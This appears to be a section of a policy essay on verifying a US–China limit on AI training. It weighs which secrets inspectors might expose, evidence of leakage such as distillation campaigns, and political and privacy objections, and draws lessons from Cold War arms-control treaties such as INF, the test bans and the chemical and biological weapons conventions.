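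The risk a state takes by admitting inspectors depends on which other secrets they would find near what they came to check. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be riskier for a closed country whose military runs the relevant sites than for an open one where civilian firms own them. By that measure, the United States should find it easier than China to open its commercial data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring reveals less. Separating the sites would not, however, protect an AI company's research, which a limit would restrict and which a rival most wants to see.

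### What there is to protect

Privacy-preserving tools would protect some secrets much better than others:

| Secret | How a rival could take it | What the tools would do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy a very large file | Keep the file on the owner's equipment or in a sealed site |
| Research ideas | Read and remember them | Hide them during checks on chips, but not if the rule restricts research itself |
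| Users' data | Read the jobs that inspectors sample | Hide it from the rival, but not necessarily from the user's own government |
| Locations and weak points of data centres | Visit them | Little, because people still have to install and guard the devices |
| Military uses | Recognise them from code, data or staff | Hide the content of the work, but not necessarily its scale |
| Unpatched software flaws | Find them in company records | Make it unnecessary to open those records |

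Weights are the easiest secret to protect because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. If the only line to the verifier carried one kilobit a second, sending the whole model would take about 250 years. A page describing a new training method has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, and could be sent in 24 seconds.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* applies the same reasoning to a company's own servers. A cap on the data leaving them could stop a thief from taking the weights even if the thief controlled every server. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that the cap cannot be lower than the amount of data customers receive. They estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, which is the size of the trillion-weight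 model. A thief who disguised the weights as 1% of that traffic could take a copy in about 100 days. The 250-year figure therefore applies only to a verifier's narrow reporting line, not to the whole data centre.

A one-terabyte storage drive fits in a pocket, so human inspectors would have to leave their devices outside. Whole-lab inspection could at least exclude the model weights, since they are not among the records that AI Frontiers proposes inspectors should read.

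Those records contain the research ideas, which an inspector can memorize and take away without any device. They also contain know-how that is unusually hard to steal. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) gives the example that a thief with the blueprints for a machine that prints advanced chips would still struggle to build one and keep it running, because that takes decades of experience. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, warns that companies are now writing such knowledge down so that AI agents can use it. An AI company's worklogs would also show which experiments had failed, which could save a rival months of work.

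Sealed replay, in which computers inside the prover's data centre repeat sampled jobs, would reveal far less. If each check produced only a yes or no, leaking the page about the training method would take at least 24,000 answers, and the prover's own computer would have to agree with each one.

Some of the most dangerous secrets inspectors could learn have nothing to do with training. Lohn notes that AI companies have a backlog of thousands of newly discovered flaws in other people's software, because their models find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. An inspector who saw such a list could pass it to military hackers the same day. A foreign government could also use users' records for blackmail, because some people now keep word-for-word archives of their conversations with AI, covering subjects they might once have discussed only with a therapist or a spouse.

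The location of a data centre is most sensitive when the armed forces use it. Large commercial sites are visible from above, but in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues expect militaries to object if a rival can find all of their chips. They suggest hardware that would report on the chips while hiding their location. That might work for a few military sites, but it would be hard to combine with a chip count that relies on in-person inspections.

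### Whether the secrets have already leaked

AI Frontiers expects inspections to leak little that states cannot already steal. It even predicts that a country racing ahead would soon lose enough secrets for its rival's algorithms to match its own. *Verification for International AI Governance* implies that such an argument would fully succeed if spying had already revealed everything inspectors might learn by accident, since there would then be no trade-off between verification and secrecy.

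The best public evidence of leakage concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts to copy their models.

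This shows that Chinese developers want what American companies have and that blocking accounts does not stop them, but not that they already have all of it. Claude's answers reveal what the model can do and something of how it reasons, though they do not contain its weights, its code or the results of Anthropic's experiments. A developer that had stolen the weights would have had much less reason to ask Claude millions of questions.

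Just Security acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves the student model. It also reports that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. This gap might suggest that not every important secret leaks immediately, but it could persist even if American companies kept no secrets, because the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China has 14%.

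There is less public evidence about conventional spying. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that other powers besides China have probably penetrated American AI laboratories. Lohn describes Chinese programmes that recruit or coerce researchers, but says that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently. One new reason is that American companies keep some of their strongest models from the public. In April, Lohn gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos, saying that China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. An inspector who measured a model's abilities would provide that information without a theft.

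Authorised access is also more reliable than spying and lasts longer. A spy may copy a file without knowing whether the method in it worked, whereas an inspector could ask the engineer, check the answer against the logs and return the following week. A company can dismiss a spy and repair the breach, but shutting out an inspector would break the agreement.

Full access would teach a rival 20% of a company's useful methods if it already knew the other 80%, but 70% if it knew only 30%. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much rivals already know. AI Frontiers is probably right about ideas that spread widely as employees change jobs, but probably wrong about detailed worklogs, software flaws and military projects.

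A limit would also reduce what a rival could do with stolen ideas, because the rival could not openly use them in a large training run. If the agreement collapsed, the ideas would become fully useful again, and the side that had learned more would have an advantage in the race that followed.

A neutral third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle avoid the trade-off between verifying compliance and exposing secrets, but only if both governments trust the inspectors to report violations and to keep the other side's spies out. Those conditions would be hard to meet when the two sides are the strongest powers in AI.

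### The American wish to stay ahead

American officials have given different reasons for not slowing down AI development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President JD Vance's response to an interviewer who asked about pausing dangerous AI development. Vance did not rule out a pause but worried that China would continue, a concern that verification could address. President Trump objects partly to sharing technology with a rival, and privacy-preserving tools would ease that concern. But Trump also wants the United States to stay ahead, and even a check that revealed no secrets would hold both countries to the same limit.

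If American companies are seven months ahead, inspection would also give China more information about frontier research than it would give the United States. The United States would learn more about Chinese chips and how the Chinese state uses AI, but probably not enough to satisfy someone whose main goal was to keep the American lead.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better verification cannot fix a bargain whose terms one side rejects. Plan A, the proposal Friedman criticizes, would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, making it attractive in Beijing but unacceptable in Washington. Beijing, in turn, would reject a deal that preserved a decisive American lead because it would see the deal as containment.

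This objection is strong against Plan A but weaker against a temporary cap. A cap would not require the United States to publish its research, and a government that feared an AI disaster might accept a smaller lead in return for a slower race. Friedman favours a gradual approach, with limited inspections of declared civilian sites and concessions that either side could reverse.

### Chinese suspicion

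Beijing's dismissive response to Amodei's September essay suggests that it may not think it needs a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of Plan A, points out that China trails in AI but leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other technologies. China's leaders may doubt that a gap of a few months in AI could be decisive, and so see no reason to accept very invasive inspections.

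In reply, a member of the AI Futures Project agreed that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, or if it did not realise how dangerous a small gap could be. But the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the side falling behind usually does. Agreement may therefore be most likely when neither government is confident of winning.

The Chinese Communist Party also has secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman note that inspections in a closed country can expose corruption or disagreement within the government, and employees' messages at a Chinese AI company might reveal either. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks of AI and still prefer a less capable industry that they controlled. Devices that never read messages would reduce the exposure, but China would still give up some control over its industry.

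China also has reason to distrust American hardware. The US loosened its controls on some AI chips in late 2025, but the commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not bought any of them, according to Lohn. Lohn suggests that Beijing wants to promote its own chipmakers, even if that causes shortages, and may fear depending on technology that a foreign power could cut off in a crisis. Members of Congress have proposed collecting location information from exported chips, and China would have reason to object to a treaty that relied on such tracking.

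Americans have the same worry about Chinese equipment. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that components from existing supply chains could place Chinese "trojan horses" in the most sensitive AI data centres. Network taps built around simple optical parts address this worry better than tracking functions hidden in a complicated chip, because each side can examine the parts. Human inspectors would avoid most of the risk of compromised hardware, but they would learn more secrets.

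### Resistance from AI companies

AI companies spend billions of dollars on models and recover the money by selling access to them. Just Security notes that this business depends on keeping the models' abilities proprietary. A company could accept that a limit was necessary and still fight a rule that let its competitors' government read its code. In the United States, it could also challenge the rule in court. Friedman points out that a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent.

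Companies have often been reluctant to show even friendly outsiders how they work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) concluded that outsiders could not reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims were accurate. The legal review of companies' answers to METR is another sign of this reluctance.

A test in August shows how technology can make access easier to accept. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the model's weights or showing Google the test questions. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the two sides ran an agreed program in an isolated part of Google's hardware, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

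Google might well have refused to give either evaluator a copy of the weights, so the test is useful evidence that privacy-preserving tools can win a company's cooperation. But enforcing a training limit would be much harder. The test covered one model, and the evaluators could rely on Google's hardware because Google was not an enemy state trying to deceive them.

### Government access to private AI use

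Other critics fear their own government more than a foreign one. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that Plan A would put nearly all AI use in monitored data centres, where optical taps would give governments physical access to the traffic as plain text. If people used AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, a government reading that traffic could follow almost everything important. Opting out would be hard, because Plan A would also ban new open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own equipment.

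The plan does provide for "zero data retention", meaning a company keeps no record of a user's requests. But according to the critique, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with that guarantee. Up to another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic version, and up to 100 billion, a million times the first cap, with none. The critic also found nothing in the plan that would force the United States or China to keep the promise.

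The AI Futures Project member replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives the group had considered, because fewer companies would control frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. The member added that Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more zero-retention use and without the ban on open-weight models. The member accepted that governments might adopt the plan and later drop its privacy protections, but said the same could happen under any other plan. Another commenter thought the governments would have little reason to include those protections in the first place.

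Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A by comparing its chip rules to those for addictive medicines. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, but most people would hardly notice. The article adds that AI companies already monitor conversations and sometimes consider reporting users to the police. These points are a good answer to the claim that registering chips leads to tyranny, but they don't address the taps, which could give a government the conversations without a company first deciding what to report.

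Whether taps would expose users depends on how the taps are designed. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the verifier sees only hashes, so a foreign government would not read anyone's conversations. But the company would have to store the original data for as long as the agreement required. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's text comes to a terabyte a day, or 365 terabytes a year, which costs little to store. The company's own government could then demand the archive. In verification research, "privacy-preserving" usually means that the prover, here the company, can keep its secrets from the verifier. It does not usually refer to the privacy of users.

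Governments could reduce the danger by having the verifier choose its samples within a day and letting the company delete everything else. The verifier then could not recheck the deleted records when better software became available. Limits on the speed of the cables between chips avoid this tradeoff, because an inspector can measure a cable's speed without recording the data it carries.

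## What past arms control shows about inspection and secrecy

When American and Soviet inspectors first entered each other's missile bases, in 1988, they worked mostly by counting and measuring. This weakens Tristan Harris's claim that nuclear arms control was impossible until the technology to verify it existed, though some of the history fits. If the claim were true, it would be a strong reason to wait for privacy-preserving verification technology before limiting AI training.

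### Counting missiles without seeing the warheads

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987) required each side to declare its missiles, launchers and support equipment, and allowed the other to check the numbers at the declared bases. In July and August 1988, American teams carried out 114 of these first inspections and Soviet teams 31. Each side could also make up to 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

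Inspectors also watched the other side burn, crush or cut up its missiles. Before a missile arrived for destruction, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead and the guidance system, so the inspectors did not learn how either worked.

Later treaties dealt with long-range weapons. START I (1991) assigned a number of warheads to each launcher, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so counting launchers gave an upper limit on deployed warheads, not the actual total. New START, which ran from 2011 to early 2026, limited deployed warheads directly. Inspectors chose one missile at a base and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the cones to hide their design, as long as inspectors could see how many there were. An annex, published by the nuclear security non-profit NTI, also let inspectors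 read a unique identifier on the missile. START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year and New START allowed 18, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

The covers were a cheap form of privacy-preserving verification, because they let inspectors count the warheads while hiding everything else about them. Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way, by checking serial numbers while the owner keeps the screens switched off.

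START I's launcher rule has an equivalent for AI chips too. A verifier could count a site's chips and assume that all of them worked on one training run all year. At the chip speed used earlier, about 790 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so a count alone could clear only sites with fewer chips. A site with 10,000 chips could complete 12 runs of that size in a year, so the verifier would have to find out what the chips were doing. Cold War missile inspectors rarely had that problem, because possessing a banned missile violated the INF Treaty regardless of how it was used.

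These treaties are also a precedent for access much narrower than inspecting a whole lab. The Americans who monitored a Soviet missile factory for years had no right to go inside it or read its engineers' messages.

### A scanner that arrived almost two years late

The factory was in Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. Up to 30 Americans lived beside it, patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter and measured vehicles as they left. The factory still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, but that missile's first stage and canister were similar to those of the banned SS-20. The treaty therefore let the Americans install an X-ray machine, CargoScan, to check which missile was inside a closed canister.

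On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress said that people cite CargoScan as the key thing that made the treaty possible, and that it measured a missile's diameter without exposing more sensitive parts of the design. The first point is weaker than the second, because CargoScan began operating only at the end of March 1990, almost 22 months after the treaty took effect, according to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. In the meantime, inspectors examined the canisters from outside and could open eight a year at random, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990).

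The promise of the scanner may still have helped persuade the United States to sign. But the two governments started with cruder checks and added the scanner later, and supporters of a staged AI agreement propose the same order.

Secrecy caused the worst dispute. The Soviets wanted to be sure that the X-ray would show only a missile's dimensions, and in March 1990 they moved three missiles out of the factory without letting the Americans scan them. US Secretary of State James Baker protested. Experts from both countries then met for five days at Votkinsk and agreed to change the procedures, and scanning began within weeks. They settled the dispute quickly because the treaty was already working and both sides wanted to keep it.

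The interim would be riskier for an AI agreement, because a smuggled SS-20 would have remained a large object its owner had to store and hide, while a secretly trained model is a file its owner can copy.

The INF Treaty also had a problem with undeclared weapons. In the same month, it emerged that East Germany had 24 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. Moscow said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect, so it no longer owned them and did not have to destroy them. A government expecting a training limit could move chips to a friendly country in the same way.

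### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 are better evidence for waiting. American, British and Soviet negotiators wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that American officials first asked for 20 visits a year and later thought eight to ten would deter cheating. By 1963 they were asking for seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union offered two or three.

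The figure of 20 came from a plan to sample 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The table shows the chance of catching at least one secret test, assuming inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognised a test when they visited its site.

| Inspections a year | If there was one secret test | If there were ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
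| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 20 | 20% | 90% |

Seven visits would have been unlikely to catch a single test, but a government planning a series of tests would have faced a serious risk of being caught. The gap between the two sides therefore mattered somewhat in practice.

The Soviet Union objected to more inspections because it wanted to protect its secrets. Khrushchev often said that three inspections were enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In his memoirs, he wrote more specifically that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman's theory describes this fear. The fear had some basis, because Eisenhower saw inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

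In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists endorsed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would record tremors inside each country and be less intrusive than inspections. Khrushchev welcomed the idea, but Kennedy replied that two or three stations were far too few. Kennedy's science adviser thought the stations could not replace inspections because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes. The stations would have protected secrets, but they did not produce an agreement while the two governments disagreed about how much evidence they would provide.

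On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The negotiators turned to a narrower treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, and signed it three weeks later. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but note that it also made underground testing routine.

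Governments could limit AI training in the same way, by restricting only what they can already check and leaving the rest for later. But forbidden training could then move to exempt sites, such as military data centres, much as the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground.

### Measuring explosions from abroad

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They ratified it in 1990. In between, both governments said they were complying, although they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion.

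Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain the measurement. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union recorded the strength of a tremor, and analysts converted it into an explosive yield using data from earlier tests. In the 1970s this had a "factor-of-2" uncertainty, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining independent kinds of seismic wave reduced the uncertainty:

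combined factor = K^(1/√Z)

where K is the factor for each method and Z is the number of methods. With K = 2, two methods gave a factor of about 1.6 and three gave about 1.5. Even with one method, a state that tested at 300 kilotons had less than one chance in 40 of registering 150 or below.

Geology caused a larger error. The hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimated the size of explosions elsewhere. It put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. The United States corrected for only about half of this difference when it measured Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990, it accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations that van der Vink and Paine consider unsupported.

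President Reagan wanted a different method, CORRTEX, in which an expanding shock wave crushes a cable that inspectors have buried near the bomb. To compare methods, the two countries ran the Joint Verification Experiment. Each measured an explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and in Kazakhstan on September 14. The cable method gave 155 to 163 kilotons for the American test, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic measurements gave 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned.

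The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with building the confidence that made ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine argue that seismic methods were already good enough, and that opponents of a complete test ban promoted CORRTEX partly as a distraction, because it requires a cable buried beside the explosion and so can't detect secret tests. They clearly wanted a complete ban, but they quote a former Pentagon official who described the same strategy. The two accounts are compatible, because an experiment can build trust even if some of its sponsors hope it will waste time.

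AI researchers could copy the joint experiment by having each country's specialists measure known workloads in the other's data centres. This would also help avoid the Nevada mistake, since a power monitor calibrated on Nvidia chips might misread Huawei chips and lead to false accusations of cheating. The threshold treaty also allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, and a similar allowance would be sensible for a FLOP cap. But seismic stations can detect nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away, and a training run sends out no comparable signal.

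Better seismic monitoring later supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, but it did not guarantee that governments would want the treaty. The updated version of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) reports that the United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, which is still not in force.

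### Why inspections for biological weapons failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a vast secret biological weapons programme. This example is the best support for the first premise of the argument for waiting, that governments need to be able to check on each other. It is weaker evidence on whether they must wait for new technology, since the convention lacked even basic inspections.

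In 1995, member states of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it on July 25, 2001. Ambassador Donald Mahley objected that visits could expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). For example, a factory's capacity could reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout could show what made it efficient.

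Mahley also argued that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have provided complete or accurate information. He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites. Better protection for secrets would have addressed his objection about secrecy, but not this one.

Secrecy may not explain the whole failure of the BWC protocol talks. Negotiators also disagreed about export controls. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have reached an impasse even without the American rejection. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, call that rejection a "huge mistake" based on illogical assessments.

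Mahley contrasted biological weapons with chemical weapons, whose main ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable factories. Limits on large training runs resemble the chemical case because those runs need big sites. Restrictions on small-scale AI research are closer to the biological case, and better algorithms would move training limits closer to it too.

### Managed access and the unused challenge inspection

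The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a compromise between openness and secrecy. Inspectors routinely visit declared sites, and any member state can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another.

During a challenge inspection, the inspected government can use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to testing for banned chemicals or their traces. The inspectors can choose rooms at random. If the government withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

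Restricting an analysis to a yes-or-no result is close to what AI researchers want from sealed replay. Covering equipment would also work for chip counts and cable checks. But logging off the computers would remove the main evidence of what the chips had been doing. An AI version of managed access would need a separate rule for job records, such as letting inspectors choose a random hour and having a sealed computer check the records from that hour.

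No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention's inspections, still has to be ready for one, and it reports on its readiness at the request of member states (OPCW, 2025). After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

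Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states do not invoke challenge inspections when a violator has a great power as its patron. Syria, for example, had Russia as its patron. The two countries that matter most for AI are great powers themselves and would probably be quick to accuse each other, but a mistaken accusation would be damaging if it set off a crisis.

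### Spying through UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it staff and equipment. Iraq long accused the inspectors of spying. The inspectors left the country in December 1998, shortly before American and British airstrikes. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. UN inspectors did not return until November 2002, under a new commission that hired its own staff.

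The episode seriously weakens the case that a neutral organisation would reassure rival states, because a powerful member used the inspections for its own purposes even though they were international. Equipment that inspectors bring with them, including network taps, would be a particular risk.

Iraq had lost a war and had no right to inspect American bases in return. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, by contrast, each side could respond to spying by expelling the other's inspectors or restricting their access. That would discourage blatant abuse, but both sides would still expect inspectors to report whatever they happened to see.

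### Inspections that start automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues wrote their proposal after a two-day research event organised by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in April 2026. They used the centre's database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47% of the time, and those organisations used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

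From this they propose an international AI inspectorate with three layers:

1. Continuous monitoring would use data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that companies volunteer.
2. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or a request from a member state.
3. Certain anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government had to make an accusation.

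The third layer, the most original, would avoid the diplomatic reluctance that has left the chemical convention's strongest power unused, because an anomaly would trigger an inspection automatically. But governments would have to agree on what counts as an anomaly, and the proposal does not suggest any thresholds. If 1,000 monitored sites each had a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm in a given month, inspectors would have to make about 120 unnecessary visits a year, more than four times START I's yearly allowance. A government could also refuse entry after an automatic trigger as easily as after an accusation.

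The INF Treaty solved this more simply by giving each side a yearly quota of visits. Neither side had to explain why it had chosen a site, so an inspection implied no accusation. In an agreement between the United States and China, quotas might achieve most of what automatic triggers are meant to do. Triggers would be more useful in a larger treaty, where a small country might be afraid to challenge a powerful one.

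Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from older arms control in other ways. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to pay 100 inspectors $1 million a year each, since the total of $100 million is about a third of the price of 10,000 H100 chips. Keeping the rules up to date may be harder. The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change every six to 24 months.

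### Which agreements waited for their tools

The table lists the main agreements in order, with the checks that existed at the start.

| Agreement | Checks at the start | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Monitoring from outside each country | Underground tests continued |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | The Soviet Union cheated, and talks on inspections failed in 2001 |
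| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Seismic stations abroad | A joint experiment in 1988 helped bring ratification in 1990 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors who counted and measured | The X-ray scanner began work in 1990 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Inspectors, from 1997 | No state has used a challenge inspection |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | A monitoring system that scientists had tested for two decades | The treaty is still not in force |

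Only the last of these clearly waited for advanced verification technology. The threshold and INF treaties came before their best verification tools, and governments improved the checks while already observing the limits. In 1963, governments chose a rule they could verify from outside. A training limit that began with inspectors would therefore have good precedents, as long as inspectors could check compliance with its first rules.

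But a list of signed treaties leaves out the agreements that failed because governments could not agree on verification. A complete nuclear test ban failed for this reason in 1963, and a treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996. The INF Treaty also depended on an unusual political change. Khrushchev would not accept even three inspections a year, whereas Mikhail Gorbachev let Americans live outside a missile factory and measure railcars, a method that was already technically possible in 1963.
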